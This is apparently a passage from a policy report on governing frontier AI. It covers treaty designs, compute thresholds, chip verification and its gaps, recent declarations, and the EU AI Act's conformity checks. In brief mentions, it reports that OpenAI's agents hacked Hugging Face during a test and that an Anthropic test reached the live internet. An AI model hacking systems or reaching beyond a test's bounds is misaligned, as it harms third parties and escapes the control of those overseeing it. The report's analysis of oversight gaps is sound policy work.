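| Ban on superintelligence | 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP; clusters above 16 H100s | Reporting, a ban on larger runs, monitored chips, limits on research | Inspectors, chip tracking, intelligence, whistleblowers | Agency with a 15-member council | Sanctions, up to military force |
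| Certification of countries | Set by international standards, for example 10^24 FLOP | Each country must license and oversee its developers | Audits of national regulators | International organisation certifies, states enforce | Loss of trade in AI products and chips |

There is no consensus on the threshold at which regulation should start. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, it ranges from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU's threshold for the most capable models is 10^25 FLOP, at the top of that range.

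### A country that fails certification

Under the standards that Trager and colleagues sketch, a country must license the training and release of models above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A licensed data centre may not sell computing power to an unlicensed developer.

Auditors from the international organisation examine the law and how the country applies it. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, already works this way and assesses countries on 11 practical outcomes. In this example, the country fails the audit because the auditors discover that a local company trained a large model without a licence and that the regulator never noticed.

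The organisation could then send experts to train the regulator's staff. At the government's request, it could also monitor the country's developers itself and leave the penalties to the national authorities. There is a precedent in aviation. After the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to help fix a serious safety concern.

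If the country still falls short, certified countries close their markets to its AI and to any product that contains it. A company in a certified country could no longer sell accounting software built on an unlicensed model from that country, for example. Certified countries may also stop exporting advanced chips there. The country's developers then lose foreign customers and the means to train their next model, which gives them a good reason to press their government for a competent regulator.

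Sanctions often fail because each state hopes others will bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A state that kept buying from a country that had failed certification would then risk its own certificate. They argue that world trade law permits such restrictions under its exceptions for safety and national security, as long as states do not use them as disguised protection for their own industries.

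The trade penalty would be hard to enforce because software crosses borders without passing through customs, and an importer may not know which model a product contains. Its effect also depends on which country fails certification. A small exporter could hardly afford to lose its foreign markets, but certified countries would hurt themselves badly by refusing American AI. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could collapse if a few major markets left.

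### What inspectors could see

Verification is easiest at the start of the supply chain, because so few companies make AI chips. According to If Anyone Builds It, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore record nearly every new chip. Chips already sold are harder to trace. The draft gives governments 120 days to find and register them, using sales records and, if necessary, the police.

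Large data centres are also easy to find, since they are big and use a lot of electricity. Smaller ones can still train a powerful model if they have enough time. The hardware method of calculating training compute, turned round, gives the rough time that a run takes:

T = C / (n × r)

T is the time in seconds, C is the training compute as before, n is the number of chips, and r is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second. For an H100 running 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, r is about 10^15. The table combines this formula with estimates, from If Anyone Builds It, of how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes.

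| Number of H100s | Chance of finding them | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Intelligence agencies could probably find them | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | May be quite difficult | 4 months |
| 16 | No monitoring required | 2 years |

A cluster of 1,000 chips, which governments might not find, could reach the threshold in under two weeks. At mid-2025 prices, the chips would have cost about $31 million, which many companies could afford. Governments cannot enforce a cap at this level with satellites alone, so the draft depends on them keeping track of the chips. Miotti's lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP would be even harder to enforce, since a single H100 could reach it in 12 days.

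Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are being used for. They can measure a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, at least with the methods of 2025, so an agency could allow only slow cables in centres without permission to train. Operators would also declare their workloads, and inspectors could rerun some of them elsewhere to see whether the results match.

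The accounts would have to be precise. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. An operator that hid 4% of those operations could train a model at the 10^24 threshold.

Future chips might report their own location and use, which would reduce the need for on-site inspectors. The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that a capable state could not easily defeat, and report little progress by mid-2025. Scholefield and colleagues rank such hardware as the least feasible method, behind inspections and remote sensing. They rank customs and financial records as the easiest, but these show only where chips went, not what anyone computes with them.

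The draft borrows challenge inspections of suspicious sites from the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a majority of the agency's council agreed, a state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. This power may be hard to use. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, partly because such a request is a public accusation. Whistleblowers might be more useful, and the draft would require states to protect them from retaliation and offer them asylum.

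### What inspectors could miss

Satellites and customs officers cannot detect better algorithms. If researchers discover a training method that is ten times as efficient, a run of 10^23 FLOP can produce a model that used to take 10^24, and 100 chips can finish it in 12 days. States could lower the threshold, but only if they heard about the discovery. A company or government that kept it secret could reach a banned level of capability while staying below the legal compute limit.

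The If Anyone Builds It draft therefore restricts the research itself. Its agency could interview researchers, track where some of them work and live, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. According to the draft's notes, the top AI companies employ an estimated 5,000 technical staff, so watching many of the leading people may be possible. The notes include the caveat that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a wholly different approach without attracting attention. Such surveillance would also heavily burden people who had done nothing wrong.

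Distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over many sites, creates a similar problem. The draft's limit of 16 H100s applies to chips that work together over a network, even if they are in different cities. But each site may look harmless by itself, and an inspector would have to find the link between sites. The draft bans research into better distributed training methods, which would slow the technique's spread, but engineers would still know the existing methods.

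Use inside a company is perhaps the most serious gap. A developer can run a finished model in its own data centre without selling it to anyone, and the chips look much the same from outside whether the model is answering customers or helping to design its successor. According to the notes to the draft, training a new model is much easier to detect than dangerous use of an existing one. In August 2025 the notes treated this as tolerable because AI did not yet seem able to speed up AI research substantially. That assumption is out of date, since leading developers now give AI agents a growing share of their research.

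Trade restrictions and rules on sales would both miss such a model, so national regulators would need access to the company's records and staff. Even then, the draft allows lighter monitoring of military and intelligence data centres, where a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so.

### Nuclear power, aviation and the ozone layer

Supporters of an AI agency often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. This is possible because a nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and which inspectors can measure. The agency monitors over 700 facilities, using about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

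AI chips are a bottleneck for advanced AI, as plutonium is for nuclear weapons, but a weaker one. Unlike plutonium, a trained model can be copied in full by a thief, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Inspecting chips can therefore delay the creation of a dangerous model, but it does much less once the model has leaked.

The IAEA also had the support of the great powers, which shared an interest in stopping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Trager and colleagues point out that its inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only the claims of states without such weapons. An AI agency would have to inspect the United States and China, because the most advanced developers are there.

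The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow are a precedent for inspections under an AI agreement, because two hostile powers accepted close monitoring. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed inspectors to watch factory gates for 13 years, and to weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving the site. Inspectors carried out hundreds of visits in the first few years of the 1991 START treaty on long-range weapons. However, missiles are far easier to count than training runs, and both treaties have since ended.

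Countries can enforce civil aviation standards by controlling which foreign airlines land at their airports. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) cannot ground an airline, but if a country falls below ICAO standards, the United States can ban that country's airlines from flying there. Trager and colleagues note that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain part of this, so it is unclear from these figures how much ICAO contributed.

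A country can refuse to admit an AI product from abroad, just as it can refuse to let a foreign plane land. It has no such control over a model that a foreign company uses only internally. Governments also have little to gain from unsafe aircraft, but some may believe that a lead in AI is worth the risk. Aviation-style rules therefore suit commercial AI products much better than secret or military projects.

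The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer shows that a framework convention can work quickly. Villalobos and Maas note that the protocol took effect only four months after its parent treaty. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and the protocol restricted trade with countries outside it. Above all, substitutes were expected soon, so manufacturers could give up the old chemicals and sell the new ones.

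Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, and states could restrict trade in it. But a developer that had to stop training at 10^24 FLOP would have only weaker models to sell, not a substitute. The comparison is more convincing for a treaty that requires safeguards, because a model with safeguards can do most of what a model without them can.

### Whether the main powers would join

Scholefield and colleagues accept that their treaty would need both the United States and China. They cite other researchers who consider any such agreement infeasible for now, because the two countries compete and their policies differ. Those researchers would rather strengthen existing bodies and non-binding agreements, which might help lead to a treaty later.

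An agreement could begin with only a few countries. The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft suggest that the United States and China could start with a narrow agreement to verify each other's compliance and add others later. That would involve fewer secrets and fewer votes, but it would still need the agreement of the two countries that are hardest to persuade. Trager and colleagues also propose letting a small group of willing states go first and use access to their markets to attract the rest.

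Villalobos and Maas fear that such groups could become rival blocs. In their scenario, the United States and its allies agree on mild safety rules that protect their lead, while China gathers countries that feel excluded and promises them a share of the benefits. A framework convention could keep both sides in one forum, though perhaps only by postponing the questions they disagree on.

Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the chips but many governments do not recognise it as a state. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States. The If Anyone Builds It draft proposes a similar arrangement for AI.

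None of these replies shows that Washington or Beijing would accept foreign inspectors in its most valuable laboratories. Economic pressure works better on smaller countries. The main powers would probably join only if they came to fear an unrestrained race more than inspection. Scholefield and colleagues suspect it may take visible harm to create that fear, so they want companies to report AI incidents even before a treaty exists.

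### Whether an agency would have too much power

The If Anyone Builds It draft would let its agency's director-general lower a compute threshold immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Approval would require a simple majority of those voting, with at least ten of the council's 15 members present, so six governments could approve a new limit that binds every member.

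Supporters can reply that AI changes too fast for slower procedures, and that the council could also dismiss the director-general. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have guaranteed seats but no veto. Lacking a veto gives these powerful states a reason not to join, but with one they could block any action the agency tried to take against them.

The permission to use force raises a different worry, because a state could attack a data centre on evidence it considers credible, and the council would review the attack only afterwards. The draft limits such attacks to what is necessary and proportionate, and forbids states to use them as a pretext for seizing territory. But the attacking government would be the first to judge its own evidence, even if it wanted an excuse to bomb a rival. A training run is also unlikely to count as grounds for self-defence under international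 law just because a treaty that the target never signed treats it that way.

States may also fear that inspectors will steal secrets. Trager and colleagues report that some governments are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology. Their design leaves inspections of advanced developers to national regulators, so that the international organisation sees less. But other countries must then trust those regulators, which may be reluctant to restrain a national champion. The organisation also still needs some technical knowledge to write good standards. For example, it cannot set a sensible compute threshold if it does not know about a tenfold gain in efficiency.

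The If Anyone Builds It notes consider a compromise in which a central agency would set the limits on AI, while states arranged their own verification and enforcement. That would remove much of the agency's power. It would also make violations harder to prove, because each state would rely on its own evidence.

### Whether poorer states would be shut out

A country with few AI experts could fail certification because it cannot afford a competent regulator, even if its companies have done nothing dangerous. It would then lose access to chips and foreign markets, and fall further behind. Under the If Anyone Builds It draft, countries that stayed out of the treaty could not normally buy AI chips either.

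Trager and colleagues' monitoring service would let small countries share one body of experts. Scholefield and colleagues mention a similar proposal for regional safety institutes. Either would be much cheaper than building a national agency from nothing, and trading partners might find a certificate from an outside body more credible.

Giving poorer countries influence is harder. Trager and colleagues want both advanced and less advanced countries on the organisation's board, but they also consider reserving seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. A poorer country could then have to pay to comply with standards that others wrote. The If Anyone Builds It draft has severe rules but gives poorer countries more influence. Each member has one vote in the general conference, and regions share ten of the 15 council seats.

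The designs are vague about what poorer countries would get in return. Under Miotti's draft, states would work in good faith towards sharing the benefits of safe AI, while Villalobos and Maas would start with broad commitments and leave the details to protocols. The Montreal Protocol created a fund through which richer countries paid for poorer ones to replace the banned chemicals. An AI treaty could create a similar fund for computing power or access to models, but its members would first have to agree on who pays.

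## What governments have committed themselves to so far

The first international treaty on AI opened for signature in 2024 and is still not in force. Since then, governments have mostly dealt with frontier models through non-binding declarations and talks.

### The Council of Europe treaty

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its framework convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Countries outside Europe that had helped negotiate it, such as the United States and Japan, could also sign. The convention covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no compute threshold and no special rules for frontier models.

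The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires each state that joins to keep AI consistent with human rights and to try to protect its democratic institutions and public debate. For example, if an official uses an AI system to help decide who receives a disability benefit, and the system can significantly affect applicants' rights, a rejected applicant must have access to enough information to contest the decision and a way to complain to an authority.

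The convention also comes close to requiring a pre-market check. States must have measures to identify and reduce the risks of AI, and these must "require, where appropriate, testing" before a system's first use and after significant changes. But each state decides when testing is appropriate, who carries it out and what counts as a pass. States must also assess whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but they can meet this duty by considering a ban and deciding against it.

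States must apply the whole convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, they need only address the risks in a way that fits the convention's purpose. Each state declares whether it will apply the main duties to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time. Norway chose to apply the duties, and Ukraine chose other measures.

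The EU declared that it would apply the convention's duties to companies through the AI Act. Two months after ratifying the convention, it postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, so an important part of the Act does not yet apply.

Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the convention's published drafts and found that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, not least by deciding to regulate companies only indirectly. They settled the most contentious points in confidential meetings, so the public record does not show which states wanted the change.

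A 2020 preparatory study gave three reasons for choosing a framework convention: detailed duties might be premature, rigid rules might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to join. Many states have signed the convention, but hardly any have ratified it. Stoyanova argues that the convention's general wording does not make its duties weaker, partly because states must interpret them in line with human rights law. That may prove true in court, where judges can give general words a more precise meaning over time, but it is less help to a regulator who has to judge a new model before its release.

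### What the treaty leaves out

The convention doesn't cover national defence. States also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities are supposed to comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. A government could therefore exempt an intelligence agency's AI from its testing rules.

The convention does not generally cover research and development on systems that nobody can use yet, which leaves much the same gap as rules on sales do. It does cover tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test that reached the live internet, as Anthropic's did, might be covered, but only if it posed that kind of threat. States must also share useful information, as appropriate, about serious risks that arise in research.

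### What happens if a state breaks the treaty

The convention has no fines or sanctions and gives no court the power to rule on disputes between its members. If two states disagree about the convention, they must seek a settlement by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. Each state must report on what it has done within two years of joining, and periodically after that. A conference of the members can discuss problems and make recommendations. A state can leave after giving a little over three months' notice.

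Enforcement would mostly happen inside each country. Each country must set up or designate an independent body to oversee compliance and give it the powers and resources it needs. The body's powers over companies would depend on national law. The convention allows only one reservation, which lets a federal country such as the United States leave some duties to its constituent states, as long as its central government is subject to the convention.

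The European Court of Human Rights may give the treaty some indirect force. Stoyanova notes that the court regularly draws on other Council of Europe treaties when interpreting the European Convention on Human Rights, and its judgments bind the states in each case. But cases usually reach the court years after the harm, and it has no jurisdiction over the United States or China.

### Why the treaty is not yet in force

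The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the EU, but not China. By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait that starts once this requirement is met. The EU counts as one ratification despite having 27 members, and it doesn't count towards the three because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. Even if four more signatories had ratified at the end of October, the convention could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027. In December 2026 it therefore creates no duty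 for anyone, including the EU, to test AI or control companies.

### The UN's panel and dialogue

The United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI and a regular forum for discussing it, but neither can make binding rules. The forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues belong to an advocacy group that had proposed an international panel, so they have a reason to stress the panel's importance.

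Governments have no duty to heed the panel, but it could still be useful if it gives them a shared account of the evidence, which they would need before agreeing on a threshold or a test. The UN's climate panel also had no power to make rules, but its first report informed the climate convention that states signed in 1992.

In September the AI panel gave a more urgent warning. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, reports that the panel described current safeguards as "unravelling" after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test. Two days later, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council and called for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. The briefing imposed no duties on governments, although the Security Council has the power to impose them on every UN member.

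A separate group of government experts at the UN is discussing a binding instrument on autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. Even if the group succeeds, the instrument would cover weapons, not the general release of frontier models.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026 Finland and Norway led a group of governments in issuing a declaration on frontier models. The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three demands:

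- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

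The word "mandatory" appears in a request about companies' own protocols, so it does not make the testing a legal requirement. A company that ignored the request would face criticism but no penalty. The newspaper report *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) describes the declaration as a call for binding government oversight, although the declaration never mentions binding rules.

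The leaders also left the capability thresholds undefined. Even if states created the proposed institution, it would convene governments when a model crossed a threshold, and those governments would then have to agree on what to do.

The official list of 21 September has 22 leaders, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which explains why some reports count 22 countries. The list includes Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States or China. Other leaders can still sign.

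Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the leaders' calls but wanted much more. He asked every country to require licences before development and before release, to make companies and in some cases their executives liable for harm, and to shut unsafe companies out of its market. Each measure would need national legislation, which the declaration does not commit any signatory to pass.

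### The Paris Call

At a meeting hosted by French president Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026, governments and companies agreed on what the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes as a structured framework for cooperation. The framework is more detailed than the September declaration, and developers signed it themselves.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the fullest official list of signatories. The nine countries are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. A news report by Stanciuc (2026), *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI.

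Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway were on both this list and the September one. Stanciuc reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic have made promises that Google, one of their main rivals, has not.

The signatories promise to build a common evaluation framework with shared technical standards and tools, paying particular attention to hacking, to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to the loss of human control. They also agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format so that others can compare them. Developers commit to disclosing their models' abilities, limits and known risks. Their promise to support outside evaluation is much looser. It applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"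 and must fit existing practices, so a developer could argue that its current arrangements with testers are enough.

The signatories also commit to complying strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This could matter in countries with demanding standards, but it adds little where the authorities have none.

The promise on shutdown is more concrete. Developers commit to having mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The Paris Call therefore goes further than the Council of Europe treaty, which mostly leaves out unreleased systems. But the developers did not agree on any test result or incident that would oblige them to use these mechanisms. The mechanisms also cannot shut down a copy of a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computers. The signatories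 acknowledge the risk that people will remove the safeguards from such models, but they do not promise a particular remedy.

The signatories commit in general terms to sharing information about incidents and building early warning systems, but the details are weaker. They recognise the value of better reporting of serious cyber incidents and losses of control, and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. They set no deadline for a report and do not define which incidents a company must disclose. Governments do promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could reveal problems that a company preferred to hide.

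The Paris Call has no procedure for dealing with a signatory that breaks its commitments. According to Stanciuc, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit in Paris, says that the agreement lacks enforcement and that there are no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair, because without a common limit one developer could release a model that another would have held back, and both could claim to have kept their commitments. CeSIA (2025) had already helped launch a campaign for red lines on AI, arguing that only an international agreement could ensure that AI is developed safely.

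### Singapore's proposal for a UN convention

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further than the September declaration in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 26 September. As Garekar reports, he said states should explore all options, including a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He also suggested an international institution to set technical standards, citing the UN's telecommunications and nuclear agencies as examples. Turkey's president similarly called for a common legal framework.

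Balakrishnan wanted the rules to include rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also wanted every state to have a real say, including those without advanced models or large armies. He did not present a draft or announce negotiations.

He rejected a halt to AI development, saying that "the genie is already out of the bottle". In his view it is too late because the United States and China are rivals and companies with frontier models have huge financial incentives to continue. He was judging what governments and companies are willing to do, not whether a halt would be technically possible. The rivalry would also make a convention with real limits harder to negotiate, though both countries would have to give up less under a treaty that let development continue.

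### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

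Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the agreement leaves unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The published accounts mention no inspections and no penalty for staying silent. If one side hid an accident, the other could protest or end the talks.

A prompt and honest warning could build some of the trust that cooperation in an assurance game requires. But it would come only after something had gone wrong, and neither side could check whether the other had reported everything.

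The White House said the dialogue would meet again by November, but it is unclear whether it did. Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, according to the US government, the two leaders agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither side has explained how this will work, and the agreement does not affect whether a company may release a model.

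The American government is willing to talk to Beijing but opposes wider rules. At the UN in September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, Aguirre reports. He has also said that beating China is what matters most in the AI race, according to Berkowitz.

China has been more favourable to international institutions in public. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, but that is still far from accepting limits on Chinese developers. Garekar quotes the Singaporean minister Balakrishnan's explanation that China suffered a century of humiliation after missing the industrial revolution and has "absolutely no intention of missing it again". This is his interpretation of Chinese motives, not a statement by Beijing.

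### Whether any of these texts could stop a release

None of these texts gives anyone the legal power to stop a company from releasing a model.

| Text | Legal duties in December 2026 | Response to a breach | Most it could do about a dangerous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | None to test or control AI until it is in force | Recommendations and negotiation | Once in force, lead a member state to require tests or a ban under its own law |
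| UN panel and dialogue | None | None | Publish evidence and bring governments together |
| Call for Control | None | Criticism | Encourage testing, or a future institution that could convene states |
| Paris Call | None | Criticism | Lead a developer to test its model or shut it down |
| US-China channel and dialogue | None made public | Protest or an end to the talks | Pass on a warning |

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model next week, and Norway's government believes the model would help terrorists make a biological weapon. Norway has signed the Council of Europe convention, the Call for Control and the Paris Call. It could use them to press the developer for test results, or raise the matter with other governments. It could keep the model off the Norwegian market only if its own law allowed that. American law and the developer would determine whether the release went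 ahead in the United States.

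## What the EU check is meant to achieve and which systems it covers

Unlike these international texts, the EU's AI Act can make it illegal to put a product on the market. Once the high-risk rules apply, a provider that sells a high-risk AI system without completing the conformity assessment will break the law, even if the system works well and harms nobody. Whether a system needs the assessment therefore depends on whether it is high-risk, and in many cases the provider will make that judgement itself.

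### What the check is for

According to Article 1 in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the Act is meant to improve the EU's internal market, encourage the use of trustworthy AI, support innovation, and protect health, safety and fundamental rights such as privacy and equal treatment.

Checking systems before they are sold helps protect people because some harm is hard to undo. A court may eventually rule that an authority was wrong to cut off someone's disability benefit, but by then the person may have lost their home.

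The check also forces providers to produce evidence that buyers can't easily gather. The EU's preamble to the Omnibus lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, vulnerability to attack and a lack of transparency as risks specific to AI. A sales demonstration is unlikely to reveal any of them. Providers must therefore test a high-risk system before release, against measures and thresholds set in advance so that they can't choose a pass mark to fit the results.

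The check is also meant to identify who is responsible for the product. An AI system may involve a model developer, a software company, an importer and a customer, and each could blame the others. Under the Act, the provider takes responsibility for meeting the requirements by signing a declaration of conformity.

That responsibility can move to a company that adapts the system. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants changes the chatbot's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then supply documentation, explain known failures and give technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system. Developers of general tools therefore have a reason to add that condition to their terms, which could leave the employer responsible for a system it cannot properly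 examine.

Finally, the Act sets one body of rules where there could have been 27 national ones. The EU adopted it mainly under its power to keep the single market working, and a provider that completes the check once can sell in every member state. Countries may still keep laws that protect workers better, or restrict remote face recognition more strictly.

### How market access gives the check its force

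The duty starts when a provider places a system on the EU market or puts it into service, even if the provider charges nothing. Putting a system into service includes building it for one's own use, so a bank that develops its own credit-scoring tool needs a conformity assessment even if it never sells the tool. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. For example, it would cover a company in India that scored loan applicants for a French bank, even if the company kept its software in India.

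A change to a system requires a new assessment if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A provider therefore cannot pass the check with a modest version and then replace it with a very different one.

To enforce the rule, an authority does not have to find a victim or prove that a system caused harm, because selling the system without the assessment is already a breach. But since most providers assess themselves, the check won't physically stop a careless or dishonest provider from selling a system. It deters such providers mainly through the fear of being caught later.

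### Why lawmakers did not rely on lawsuits

The EU requires checks before sale instead of letting companies sell freely and leaving victims to sue. The European Commission's web page *AI Act* explains that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision, which makes it difficult to tell whether an employer or a benefits office has treated someone unfairly. The Commission concludes that existing law gives some protection but not enough.

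The difficulty is real, although the Commission proposed the Act and so is not a neutral judge of whether Europe needed it. A rejected job applicant sees only their own rejection, but to prove discrimination they may need to know how the system scored everyone else. Many will never learn that an AI system was involved. Those who do may find their own loss too small to justify a lawsuit, even if the same fault has affected thousands of people.

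Article 7 of the Act lists what the Commission must consider before adding a use to Annex III, including whether people can realistically opt out, whether they are in a weak position compared with the deployer, and whether the harm is easy to reverse. The Commission must also consider what remedies EU law already offers, except claims for damages, so the possibility of suing for compensation is no reason to keep a dangerous use off the list.

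In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) warn that providers can still face product liability lawsuits after the check, even with CE marking. They add that a completed assessment will often not show that a system meets every safety requirement.

### AI in regulated products

Article 6 sets two conditions for what European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) calls the product safety route. The AI must be a product covered by Annex I or a safety component of one, and that product must already need third-party assessment.

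The Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, performance or non-safety quality control does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

In a lift, for example, AI that stops the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component, while AI that predicts where people will be waiting, so that the lift arrives sooner, normally is not. But the prediction software would also count as a safety component if a fault in it could make the lift move with its doors open. The provider therefore has to consider what happens when a system fails, even if the system is only meant for convenience.

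The Omnibus also excludes products that need outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. For example, a wireless speaker with an AI assistant does not become high-risk just because a notified body has to examine its radio.

Annex I has two sections. Section A now contains 11 laws on products such as toys, lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. High-risk AI in these products must meet the Act's requirements, which are checked as part of the product's own conformity assessment. Section B covers cars, trains, ships, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery. The Act's requirements apply to these products only if lawmakers or the Commission write them into the separate rules for each sector.

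Even under Section A, providers may have fewer duties. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where a product law already offers equivalent protection, so that providers can skip the matching duties in the AI Act. It may do this only if the overall level of protection does not fall.

Until the Omnibus, it was unclear whether Article 6 treated AI as high-risk when the manufacturer could avoid an outside assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid using a notified body by following harmonised standards, the European technical standards that give a presumption of conformity. Suppose a toy company follows such standards for a ride-on car that uses AI to brake before obstacles. Under a literal reading of Article 6, the braking system might not be high-risk, because the company does not need an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues argued that it should count as high-risk, since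 another article regulates high-risk AI in this situation and would otherwise be pointless. The Omnibus supports their reading, because it provides that a manufacturer with the option to rely on standards keeps that option when its product is classified as high-risk.

### Risk that the AI itself adds

The product route adopts each product law's judgement of how dangerous a product is, and most of those laws were written without AI in mind. This weakness is harder to resolve through interpretation. Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, compared the assessment procedures for every type of product in Section A and concluded that the Act ignores the extra risk AI can bring to a product that used to be fairly safe.

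An electric wheelchair, for instance, usually belongs to the lowest risk class of medical devices, where manufacturers can declare compliance themselves. If the manufacturer adds AI that steers around obstacles, a mistake could send the user down a flight of stairs. But as long as the wheelchair stays in the same class, it needs no outside assessment, so the AI is not high-risk under Article 6(1).

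Jacobs and colleagues found a more striking gap in custom-made medical devices. Medical device law exempts these devices from third-party assessment, even when it places them in a high risk class, unless they are implants in the highest class. It relies on other safeguards instead. Custom-made software that helps doctors make life-or-death decisions could therefore fall outside all of the AI Act's high-risk duties, although a similar mass-produced program would not.

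According to the Act's recitals, AI can create risks that product laws do not address, so it is odd that the classification rule makes no allowance for them. Jacobs and colleagues wrote before the Omnibus passed, but their criticism still holds. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, kept the third-party assessment condition, and did not add the fallback rule for exempt products that they consider missing.

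The article shows a gap in the law, but it doesn't count the devices affected or report any injuries, so it can't show how many dangerous products fall through that gap. Its authors work for a body that accredits organisations to carry out conformity assessments. That body might gain from a rule that required more of them, although the article states that its views are not necessarily those of the body.

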